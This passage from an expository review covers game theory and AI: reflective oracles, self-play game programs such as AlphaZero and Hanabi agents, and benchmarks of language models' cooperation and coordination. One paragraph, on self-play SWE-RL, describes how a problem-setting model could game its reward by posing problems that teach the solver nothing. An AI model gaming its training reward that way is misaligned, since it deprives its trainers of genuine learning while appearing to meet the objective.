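The oracle avoids paradox by answering some questions at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Neither answer is then wrong, because the probability is neither above nor below the one in the query. A player in matching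 pennies likewise avoids being outguessed by choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to define a set of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow. It also includes the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. Players can therefore allow for the possibility that their opponents are exactly as capable as they are.

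Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the set because the set lacks purity. Some of its strategies use the oracle to randomise and have no non-random counterpart in the set. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs can't vary by arbitrary amounts, and because the oracle can make heads and tails worth exactly the same to a player.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who use this set of strategies meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so in a repeated game with known payoffs, their play eventually comes very close to an approximate equilibrium. The 2016 paper claimed something similar without a full proof. It also claimed that the players must know that the others reason in the same way, which turns out to be unnecessary.

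Players who don't know what game they are in can still play badly. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players are unknowingly in a repeated game of matching pennies. The player who wants to match repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails. The player who wants to mismatch always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. It could win every round by learning the pattern, but its prior makes it nearly certain that playing anything other than heads would mean getting nothing ever again. It never tries, so it never finds out that this is false. Both players already act optimally given their beliefs, so greater reasoning ability would not change how they play.

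Experimenting solves this problem. In a method called *Thompson sampling*, a player picks one hypothesis about its surroundings at random, giving likelier hypotheses a higher chance. It acts for a while as if this hypothesis were true, then updates its probabilities and picks again. Players who all do this come to play approximate best responses to each other with a probability that approaches 1, even if at first they didn't know that other players existed. The guarantee covers only situations that come up, so players may still be wrong about what would happen if someone did something unexpected, such as carrying out a threat.

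No computer could run a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one more and more closely, but it can't determine at any point how close it has come. More computing power would improve the approximation without removing this uncertainty.

The theorems also require all the players to use the same reflective oracle, and more computing power wouldn't remove that requirement. Many such oracles are possible. Where several patterns of belief would be consistent, the oracle picks one, so sharing an oracle in effect settles in advance which equilibrium the players will expect. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle in general, though they speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two AI systems with only their intelligence in common would have no obvious reason to share an oracle.

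Even players who share an oracle may not get a result they like. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two agents using Thompson sampling in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma need not learn to cooperate, because always defecting is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and chance.

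## What self-taught game-playing programs discovered alone

The theorems about learning describe idealised players, some of which no computer could run exactly. Researchers have also built programs that learn a game by playing against themselves, starting from random moves and without seeing any human games. These programs are the closest thing so far to a test of whether an agent would discover good strategy alone.

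In *self-play*, a program controls all the players in a game and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led to a win. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) traces the method from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, to the programs of the AI company DeepMind. AlphaGo, whose 2016 victories at Go made the method famous, learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without them, and AlphaZero then taught itself Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). According to the textbook, self-play was faster than training on the games of human grandmasters.

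### Why zero-sum games favour convergence

Most of these successes are in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy is as good as any other. To see why, suppose Rowena plays *A* and Colin plays *B* in one equilibrium of such a game, and they play *A*′ and *B*′ in another. Let *u*(*A*, *B*) be Rowena's payoff when they play *A* and *B*.

- Rowena can't gain by switching from *A* to *A*′ against *B*, so *u*(*A*, *B*) ≥ *u*(*A*′, *B*).
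- Colin can't gain by switching from *B*′ to *B* against *A*′. His gain would be her loss, so *u*(*A*′, *B*) ≥ *u*(*A*′, *B*′).

Rowena therefore gets at least as much from *A* and *B* as from *A*′ and *B*′. The same argument with the labels swapped shows the reverse, so both equilibria give her the same payoff, and so does the pair *A*′ and *B*. That pair is also an equilibrium, because *A*′ does as well against *B* as Rowena's best response does, and *B* does as well against *A*′ as Colin's best response does.

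Two programs that separately learned different equilibria of such a game could therefore play each other without either being worse off. But in Chicken, two programs that had each learned to dare would crash.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. But some learning methods never reach a solution. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always learned the best response to its latest strategy would go from rock to paper to scissors and back. Designers prevent this by averaging over the program's past strategies, as some regret-based methods do, or by limiting how much each round of learning can change its strategy.

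### Poker and Stratego

Games with hidden information are a harder test than chess, because a good player has to be unpredictable. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat champions at two-player Texas hold'em poker. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that Libratus made aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot) at a time when top players did not use them.

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, while a Texas hold'em player can have only 1,326 different hands. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch, and DeepMind (2022) reported that it ranked in the all-time top three among human experts on Gravon, the largest online platform for the game. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its play as approaching an approximate equilibrium.

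The best humans remained ahead at Stratego until Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) present in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training it cost only a few thousand dollars. A program built with the same techniques also beat three world champions at Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego that calls for more bluffing.

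Self-play also produced a superhuman player of Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that after seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18.

Equilibrium play alone would not take full advantage of a weak opponent. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a self-taught program for two very small versions of poker. The program played close to equilibrium against strong opponents and also exploited the mistakes of deliberately flawed ones.

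These results are strong evidence that a program can learn without human examples to act as game theory recommends, and better than any human. But like the chimpanzees, it can do this without knowing the theory.

### What the designers supplied

The programs had no human games to learn from, but their designers gave them the rules and defined what counts as winning. Some designers also built game theory into the learning method. DeepNash, for example, learned through Regularized Nash Dynamics, which its designers chose because it leads towards equilibrium. The Generals.io program is a clearer case of independent discovery because it used a standard learning method and was rewarded only for winning.

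Self-play also requires an enormous number of games. Sokota and colleagues wrote a simulator that carries out millions of moves per second. They expect their approach to work for problems where someone can build a fast and accurate simulator, which nobody has for a trade dispute or a war.

Without a fixed game to win, a program can stop learning from self-play. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a method in which one copy of a program sets problems and another tries to solve them. The problem-setter gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds rarely, but sometimes. The paper shows that a sufficiently intelligent problem-setter could achieve this success rate with problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

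### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

A self-taught program might play well by using the same ideas as people or completely different ones. AlphaZero is a good test because people have spent centuries naming the important features of a chess position, and AlphaZero was trained without any of this work.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts inside the program. When AlphaZero's neural network examines a position, each of its 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers. The researchers tested whether a simple formula could work out a human concept from those numbers:

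1. They defined each concept as a calculation on a chess position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose programmers had written formulas for such things as the safety of the king.
2. They took about 100,000 positions from human games and recorded both the value of the concept and the network's numbers.
3. They fitted a weighted sum of the network's numbers to the concept, forcing most of the weights to be zero so that the formula stayed simple.
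4. They tested the formula on 30,000 new positions. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant that the formula did no better than always guessing the average.

Many concepts were easy to predict from the trained network but not from the untrained one. The score for Stockfish's overall judgement of who is winning rose above 0.75. The network also contained information about whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Most of these concepts began to appear about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run. Early in training, AlphaZero's judgement of a position depended mainly on which pieces each side had. King safety and the freedom of the pieces to move became important later.

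AlphaZero's concepts did not fully match human ones. The researchers had little success finding several concepts about pawns in AlphaZero, although this may be because their formulas were too simple. AlphaZero also seemed to value an imbalance of pieces differently from Stockfish.

When the researchers trained AlphaZero a second time, the same concepts developed in a very similar way. This supports Minsky's idea that some concepts are so useful that different minds will find them. But both runs used the same network design and learning method. The researchers also searched only for concepts that people already had, and a formula that predicts a concept doesn't prove that the program uses that concept to choose moves.

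### Concepts that were new to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected, looking for a pattern in the numbers the network computed that was stronger throughout the preferred sequence. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

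Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They first showed an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero example positions for each concept with the stronger version's moves, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from games between top human players, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

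Four leading grandmasters tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each had only 12 or 16 puzzles in each test, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle. All of them studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there is no way to tell how much they would have improved from practice alone.

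In one puzzle, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king, to gain space and open up the position. The grandmaster who saw this solution called the pawn move "not natural". This grandmaster found AlphaZero's moves in none of four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions, and in two of four afterwards. Another concept involved playing for space while a pawn down. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in an earlier puzzle but not in a later one.

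Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats a concept as relevant. Human players learn rules of thumb for the opening, such as bringing the king to safety early, and these influence which moves they consider. AlphaZero never learned these rules, so it will leave its king in the centre if something else matters more. If this is right, different minds studying the same game may find many of the same ideas and still weigh them differently.

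### Why separately trained programs fail at Hanabi

In games that reward coordination, a program can play very well with copies of itself but badly with other partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

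A program that practises with itself will settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, because it can always match its own choice. A second program, trained separately, will do the same but will probably settle on a different lever. They have a one in nine chance of matching, so they will average about 0.11 points. They would do much better if both chose the lever worth 0.9, because it is the only one with a different value.

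The researchers found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players take turns giving a limited hint about a partner's cards, discarding a card or playing one. They share a score of up to 25. Because hints are scarce, good partners develop conventions that give hints extra meaning.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 programs with the same self-play method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The programs averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 in *cross-play*, where each program played with the others. One program would hint at a particular colour to signal that its partner should discard the first card, but its new partner treated the hint as a signal to play the second card.

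These programs disagreed even though they had identical interests, knew the rules perfectly and were each outstanding players. Getting better at self-play would not have helped, since a self-play score of 23.97 is already close to the maximum.

Hu and colleagues' solution, Other-Play, relabels the colours at random for each player during training. A program can't learn that "blue" means "discard your first card" if its partner sees blue as red, so it has to find a strategy that works however its partner labels the colours. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score to 15.32. Training the program to also predict whether each of its cards is safe to play raised the score to 22.07.

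*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that programs trained with Other-Play tend to adopt the same convention, in which a hint about a card's number means the partner should play that card. The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, but the numbers are not, because players have to play each colour in ascending order. The numbers therefore provide a focal point built into the game's structure.

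Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play program and 9.15 with one trained by ordinary self-play. They still lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play program, compared to 85 per cent with the ordinary self-play program.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which players compete to control a map of Europe. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, but the support works only if the order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other, so they have to form alliances through their moves.

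Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA on two versions of Diplomacy without using human games. Both versions had the same map and rules, but one had two players and the other had seven.

In the two-player version, which is zero-sum, DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 78 per cent on average, after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. The humans could play as many practice games as they wanted beforehand. DORA was still far from equilibrium, because another program trained solely to beat it won 90.5 per cent of the time. No opponent could average more than 50 per cent against an equilibrium strategy if the players took turns at each side. A program can therefore beat top human players at a zero-sum game and still have large weaknesses.

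In the seven-player version, the researchers placed one program among six copies of another. A program as good as its opponents would score about 14.3 per cent. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-start" program used the same kind of self-play as DORA but began from human games.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
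| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start program | 2.2% |

DORA beat SearchBot by a wide margin when it was in the majority, but did slightly worse than average when it was alone among SearchBots. A program that was simply stronger would have done well in both cases. A DORA program even did badly among copies of another DORA program that differed only in its random starting point. Bakhtin and colleagues think that each training run reached a different equilibrium, with its own conventions about who attacks and who supports.

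The number of players can't be the whole explanation, because self-taught programs have also beaten professionals at six-player poker. In Diplomacy, unlike poker, players need to form temporary alliances and coordinate their moves to make progress. The human-start program's success against SearchBot suggests that human games gave it conventions that SearchBot shared. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives the more obvious example of a program that teaches itself a cooperative game with free conversation. It would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however well it played with its copies.

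### How far newer methods close the gap

Researchers now have several ways to train programs to play with unfamiliar partners. One approach almost eliminates the difference between self-play and cross-play scores, but it lowers self-play scores. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play programs scored 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 with each other. Programs trained by the basic version of off-belief learning, which uses no conventions, scored 20.52 and 20.41. They were better partners for strangers because they lacked the private conventions that made the Other-Play programs so good with themselves.

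These tests usually pair programs produced by the same code, whereas real companies would write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) instead wrote 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details, and trained each eight times on Yokai, a cooperative game. They discarded the 11 versions that played badly even with themselves. The remaining programs scored 4.89 on average with programs from the same version and 4.85 with programs from other versions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Small differences in programming therefore need not prevent coordination. But all the programs used Other-Play, as if their designers had agreed on it beforehand, and the study covered only one game.

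Other recent methods focus on what a program encounters during training. Programs commonly practise with many different partners, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, say that this often fails to prepare a program for new ones. Their method instead blocks off parts of the game, so that the program experiences a wider range of poor play by its partner, and they report better results with both unfamiliar programs and people. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary both the partners and the surroundings, and report that their program did better than the alternatives they tested when partners and surroundings were both new.

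People often coordinate by looking at the same thing. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to programs by rewarding them for paying attention to the same prominent objects as their partners. These programs coordinated better with strangers than programs trained with methods like Other-Play. In effect, they learned to use focal points in their surroundings.

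These methods have narrowed the gap considerably, but in each case human designers recognised the problem and changed the training to address it. For Other-Play, they also had to specify which features of the game were interchangeable. A far more capable agent might work this out for itself. Hu and colleagues prove that if one player uses Other-Play, its partner can do no better than to use it too. But the agent would still have to expect its partner to choose the same method and see the same features as interchangeable.

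The original self-play programs are also a harsh test of intelligence, because their training gave them no reason to prepare for strangers and they couldn't learn a new partner's conventions as they played. An agent that expected to meet strangers could avoid arbitrary conventions, and one that played many games with the same partner could learn that partner's habits. Neither ability would settle a negotiation between sides that want different outcomes, a problem that doesn't arise in Hanabi or the lever game.

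## What language models know about game theory and how they play

Unlike the self-taught programs, which had never read anything about strategy, language models learn from text that includes game theory textbooks and research papers. Current models know game theory in the sense that they can state its results. It is less clear whether they use this knowledge when they play, and whether it leads models from different companies to make the same choices.

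### Games that no textbook covers

A model that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma may have worked out that defecting gives a higher payoff, or it may only remember the textbook answer. Games that didn't exist when the model was trained help distinguish the two. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that invents two-player zero-sum card games with betting. In one of these games, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight, can risk a chip to peek at one of the opponent's cards, and loses three points at the end for each king. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 such games. They received the rules and a list of legal moves, and had no memory of earlier matches.

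Newer and larger models generally did better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested in September 2026, came first, although its lead over the next three models could be due to chance. The researchers could calculate an exact equilibrium for 27 of the games. Against an opponent that played the equilibrium strategy, the five frontier models broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. In 99.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other move would have done better against that opponent.

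A player can break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one. In matching pennies, for example, a player who always picks heads breaks even against a coin-flipper. The language models typically didn't randomise as equilibrium play requires, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. Their opponents couldn't learn this, because each match was a single deal. The researchers estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models' predictability, but the estimate assumes that the models' other moves all follow the equilibrium strategy.

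A model might fail to randomise because it can't work out the right probabilities, or because it knows them but can't act on them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) separates these explanations. In one task the model plays a version of matching pennies, and in another the researcher tells it the probabilities and asks it only to act on them. The model also plays with and without a tool that generates random choices.

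The best models were very good at finding a best response when they knew their opponent's strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play against simple programs and scored their responses from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 1 when they were told the program's strategy, but 0.81 and 0.71 when it was hidden. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, scored 0.53 in both cases.

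A model tested on a new game can't have memorised the solution. But it could have learned general principles of bluffing and betting from books about poker, so the test doesn't show that it would have found the method alone. Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they set out to measure how well models transfer such general knowledge.

### Familiar games with unfamiliar payoffs

Another approach is to disguise a well-known game or change its payoffs. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that reason step by step usually choose equilibrium actions in famous games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In games with random payoffs and no names or stories, it reports a success rate of 34 per cent when each player had two strategies, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five. These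 results are not directly comparable with those from the card games, because a player can often find a good move without solving the whole game.

Extra training helped with only some games. Models that had practised on random games could solve a game with three strategies per player when it was hidden inside a table with twelve, if they could rule out the other nine one by one. They failed when the extra strategies had random payoffs. The models had apparently learned to eliminate bad strategies, which is only one part of finding an equilibrium.

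Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the payoffs of an Ultimatum Game played for 100 points. Responders normally get nothing if they refuse an offer, yet people often refuse less than about a third of the total. In the altered version, refusing pays the responder 40 points, so a responder who wants the most points should refuse any offer below 40. A model that relies on its memory of the human experiments would accept 33 or 37.

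Bin Tareaf presented twelve models with fixed offers between 10 and 50 points, in a game where refusing gave them 40. Only R1-Distill, a small model, switched from refusing to accepting at the right point. It refused offers of up to 37 points more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human pattern rather than the new payoffs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points.

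All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so their failures are weak evidence about models like GPT-6 Astra. Only R1-Distill had been trained specifically to reason, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode that several of the others had. The results therefore suggest that models often rely on what they remember when they answer without reasoning first.

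Some of the models also reacted to details that would not affect a model applying game theory. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the two actions of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma appeared, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

### Predicting a partner without adapting to it

In an early study, a model failed to act on what it could predict. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 144 different two-player, two-option games of ten rounds each. The researchers labelled the options F and J so that the names would give no hints. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and worse in games that require coordination.

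In the Battle of the Sexes, people who play repeatedly often take turns, so that each gets their preferred option half the time. When researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated in this way, GPT-4 failed to alternate with it. GPT-4 coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move before choosing its own, so it could evidently foresee the program's moves but didn't use that information without being prompted.

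In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 also never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers had told GPT-4 that the game had ten rounds, and defecting against a partner who will always cooperate earns the most points. When they told GPT-4 that its partner sometimes made errors, it went back to cooperating in the third round.

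Later models have coordinated better, but unevenly. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination in a repeated Battle of the Sexes and GPT-4o reached a moderate level, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives a theoretical argument, similar to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, that models that learn to predict their opponents should eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't establish which one.

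Researchers can also misjudge whether a model is using game theory. In one experiment, models kept cooperating in 89 to 95 per cent of cases through the fifteenth and last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the models had known when the game would end, the equilibrium would have been to defect in every round. But nobody had told them, and without that information, cooperating for as long as the other player does can be an equilibrium. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study on this point.

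### How the chance of another round affects cooperation

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied the chance that a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would continue, and told the models the odds. Each player got 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. By the same calculation as for Proto and colleagues' game, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round, δ, is at least ½.

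The researchers ran tournaments with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of the five phases, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. The models cooperated at these rates:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
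| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the first two conditions, δ is 0.9 and 0.75, so mutual cooperation can last. In the third, δ is only 0.25, and the theory recommends defecting. The Prisoner's Dilemma presumably appeared many times in the training data of both Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but only Gemini followed the theory in the third condition. It switched almost entirely to defecting and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and had died out by the third phase.

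Payne and Alloui-Cros call these patterns "strategic fingerprints". They ran each condition only once, with small models, so the differences might not hold for other models from the same companies. The differences were also smaller in a tournament where the only players were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and two simple programs. All three models cooperated more than 92 per cent of the time.

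### Does more reasoning lead to less cooperation?

If models cooperate mainly because they haven't thought the game through, models trained to reason should cooperate less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a public goods game. Each of seven copies of a model received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent, and its members shared it equally. If all seven were in the same pool, each token a player contributed returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of a token to that player. Each player therefore did best by contributing nothing, although everyone did better if all contributed everything.

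The players could also choose between two groups each round. In one, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. People who played a similar game in an earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

| Model | Average contribution | Share of contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
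| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, explained that it could earn the most by contributing nothing while the others contributed. But the paper's title overstates its results, because o3-mini, also a reasoning model, mostly kept contributing about half its tokens at its low and medium settings, whatever the others did. The researchers ran o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini only once each.

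The instructions also didn't tell the models what to try to achieve. A model that wanted the group to do well had no reason to free-ride, however well it could reason. A model's payoffs in the game-theoretic sense, like a human player's, depend on what it cares about, and the points in the experiment may not capture this.

More recent results are also mixed. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by 99 percentage points. But Anthropic's more capable models cooperate more than its cheaper ones.

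### Differences between companies' models

The comparison of Anthropic's models comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were fairly alike in how many steps ahead they reasoned and how competitively they bid in auctions, but they differed widely in how often they cooperated in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. People who play the Prisoner's Dilemma once cooperate about 37 per cent of the time on average.

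The models also differed in how they treated the last round, when a defector no longer has to fear retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth round. Affonso's experiment can't show whether Opus did so because it gave weight to the other player's result or because it didn't apply the argument for defecting.

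These figures are less precise than they look. Affonso tested the frontier models only once in each condition and only against fixed strategies, whereas the cheaper models also played each other. A model that returns cooperation for cooperation will cooperate less often if it meets more defectors. But the difference in opponents can't explain the gap between the extremes, because after an opponent had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 2.1 per cent.

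There are reasons to doubt the finding that models converge on coordination. Affonso's measure averages over six games, including matching pennies, where only one player wants to match. The paper also reports more trials in one part of the study (54,560) than in total (51,906).

The playing styles that distinguished developers' models in 2025 have not lasted. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also finds that a model's developer is the best predictor of how a population of agents evolves. Gemini 2.5 Flash led to aggressive populations in up to 77 per cent of runs under some conditions, and GPT-5.4 Mini led to cooperative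 ones in 70 per cent of runs with one kind of prompt.

Since all these companies' models can state the same theory, knowing it can't explain why they cooperate at such different rates. Affonso suggests that the models share their formal reasoning because they learned it from similar texts, and differ in cooperation because each company then shapes its models' behaviour with its own methods. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can vary those methods to test it.

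### Coordinating with copies and with strangers

A model that knows it is playing a copy of itself has extra information about how the other player is likely to choose. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had thirteen models play each game once, without communicating, knowing only that the other players were running the same model. In two-player games, two frontier models consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium, and in several types of game they came close to the best joint result. Similarly, capable models tend to favour cooperating with a copy when researchers ask them about Newcomb-like problems. But in the experiments, the models did much worse in teams of four or more, especially when they had many options.

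*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies how copies of a language model settle on a convention. In each step, two agents chosen at random from a group of 24 each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and didn't know it belonged to a larger group.

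Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents each settled on a single letter within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because most of them picked it from the start. With shorter lists, a group could still come to favour a letter even if its members had no detectable preference at first. In a two-letter version, agents almost always kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure, but they began to treat the two letters differently as their memories filled up.

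Different models favoured different letters, and each group contained only copies of one model. Groups built on different models could therefore settle on different conventions, as the Hanabi programs from separate training runs did.

Critics replied that the models might be reproducing a well-known experiment on people that was described in their training data. Bin Tareaf found that ten of the twelve small models also formed conventions. At first the agents hardly negotiated, because much of their agreement came from already favouring the same names. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of the eight models tested still reached agreement every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long.

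*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models on games with focal points. It warns that individually competent models could still fail to coordinate with each other if they find different options salient.

### Do larger models come to represent the world alike?

Some researchers think that AI models become more alike as they improve, which would make it easier for them to share knowledge and expectations. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. A model turns each picture or sentence it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data and type of input.

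One way to test whether two models group things similarly is to give both the same items and compare each item's nearest neighbours, the items that a model represents as most similar to it. If there are 1,000 items and researchers list ten neighbours for each, two models with nothing in common would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours by chance. A much larger overlap means that the models group the items in similar ways. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grows as models become more capable.

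*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) showed that some of the apparent similarity comes from the method. Scores tend to rise with model size. They also rise when researchers compare many layers of two networks and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance, and using the resulting scores as a baseline.

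After this correction, larger models still agreed more about which items were close neighbours, but the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. For example, two large models might agree that wolves are most like dogs without agreeing about how far both are from teapots. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangements converge.

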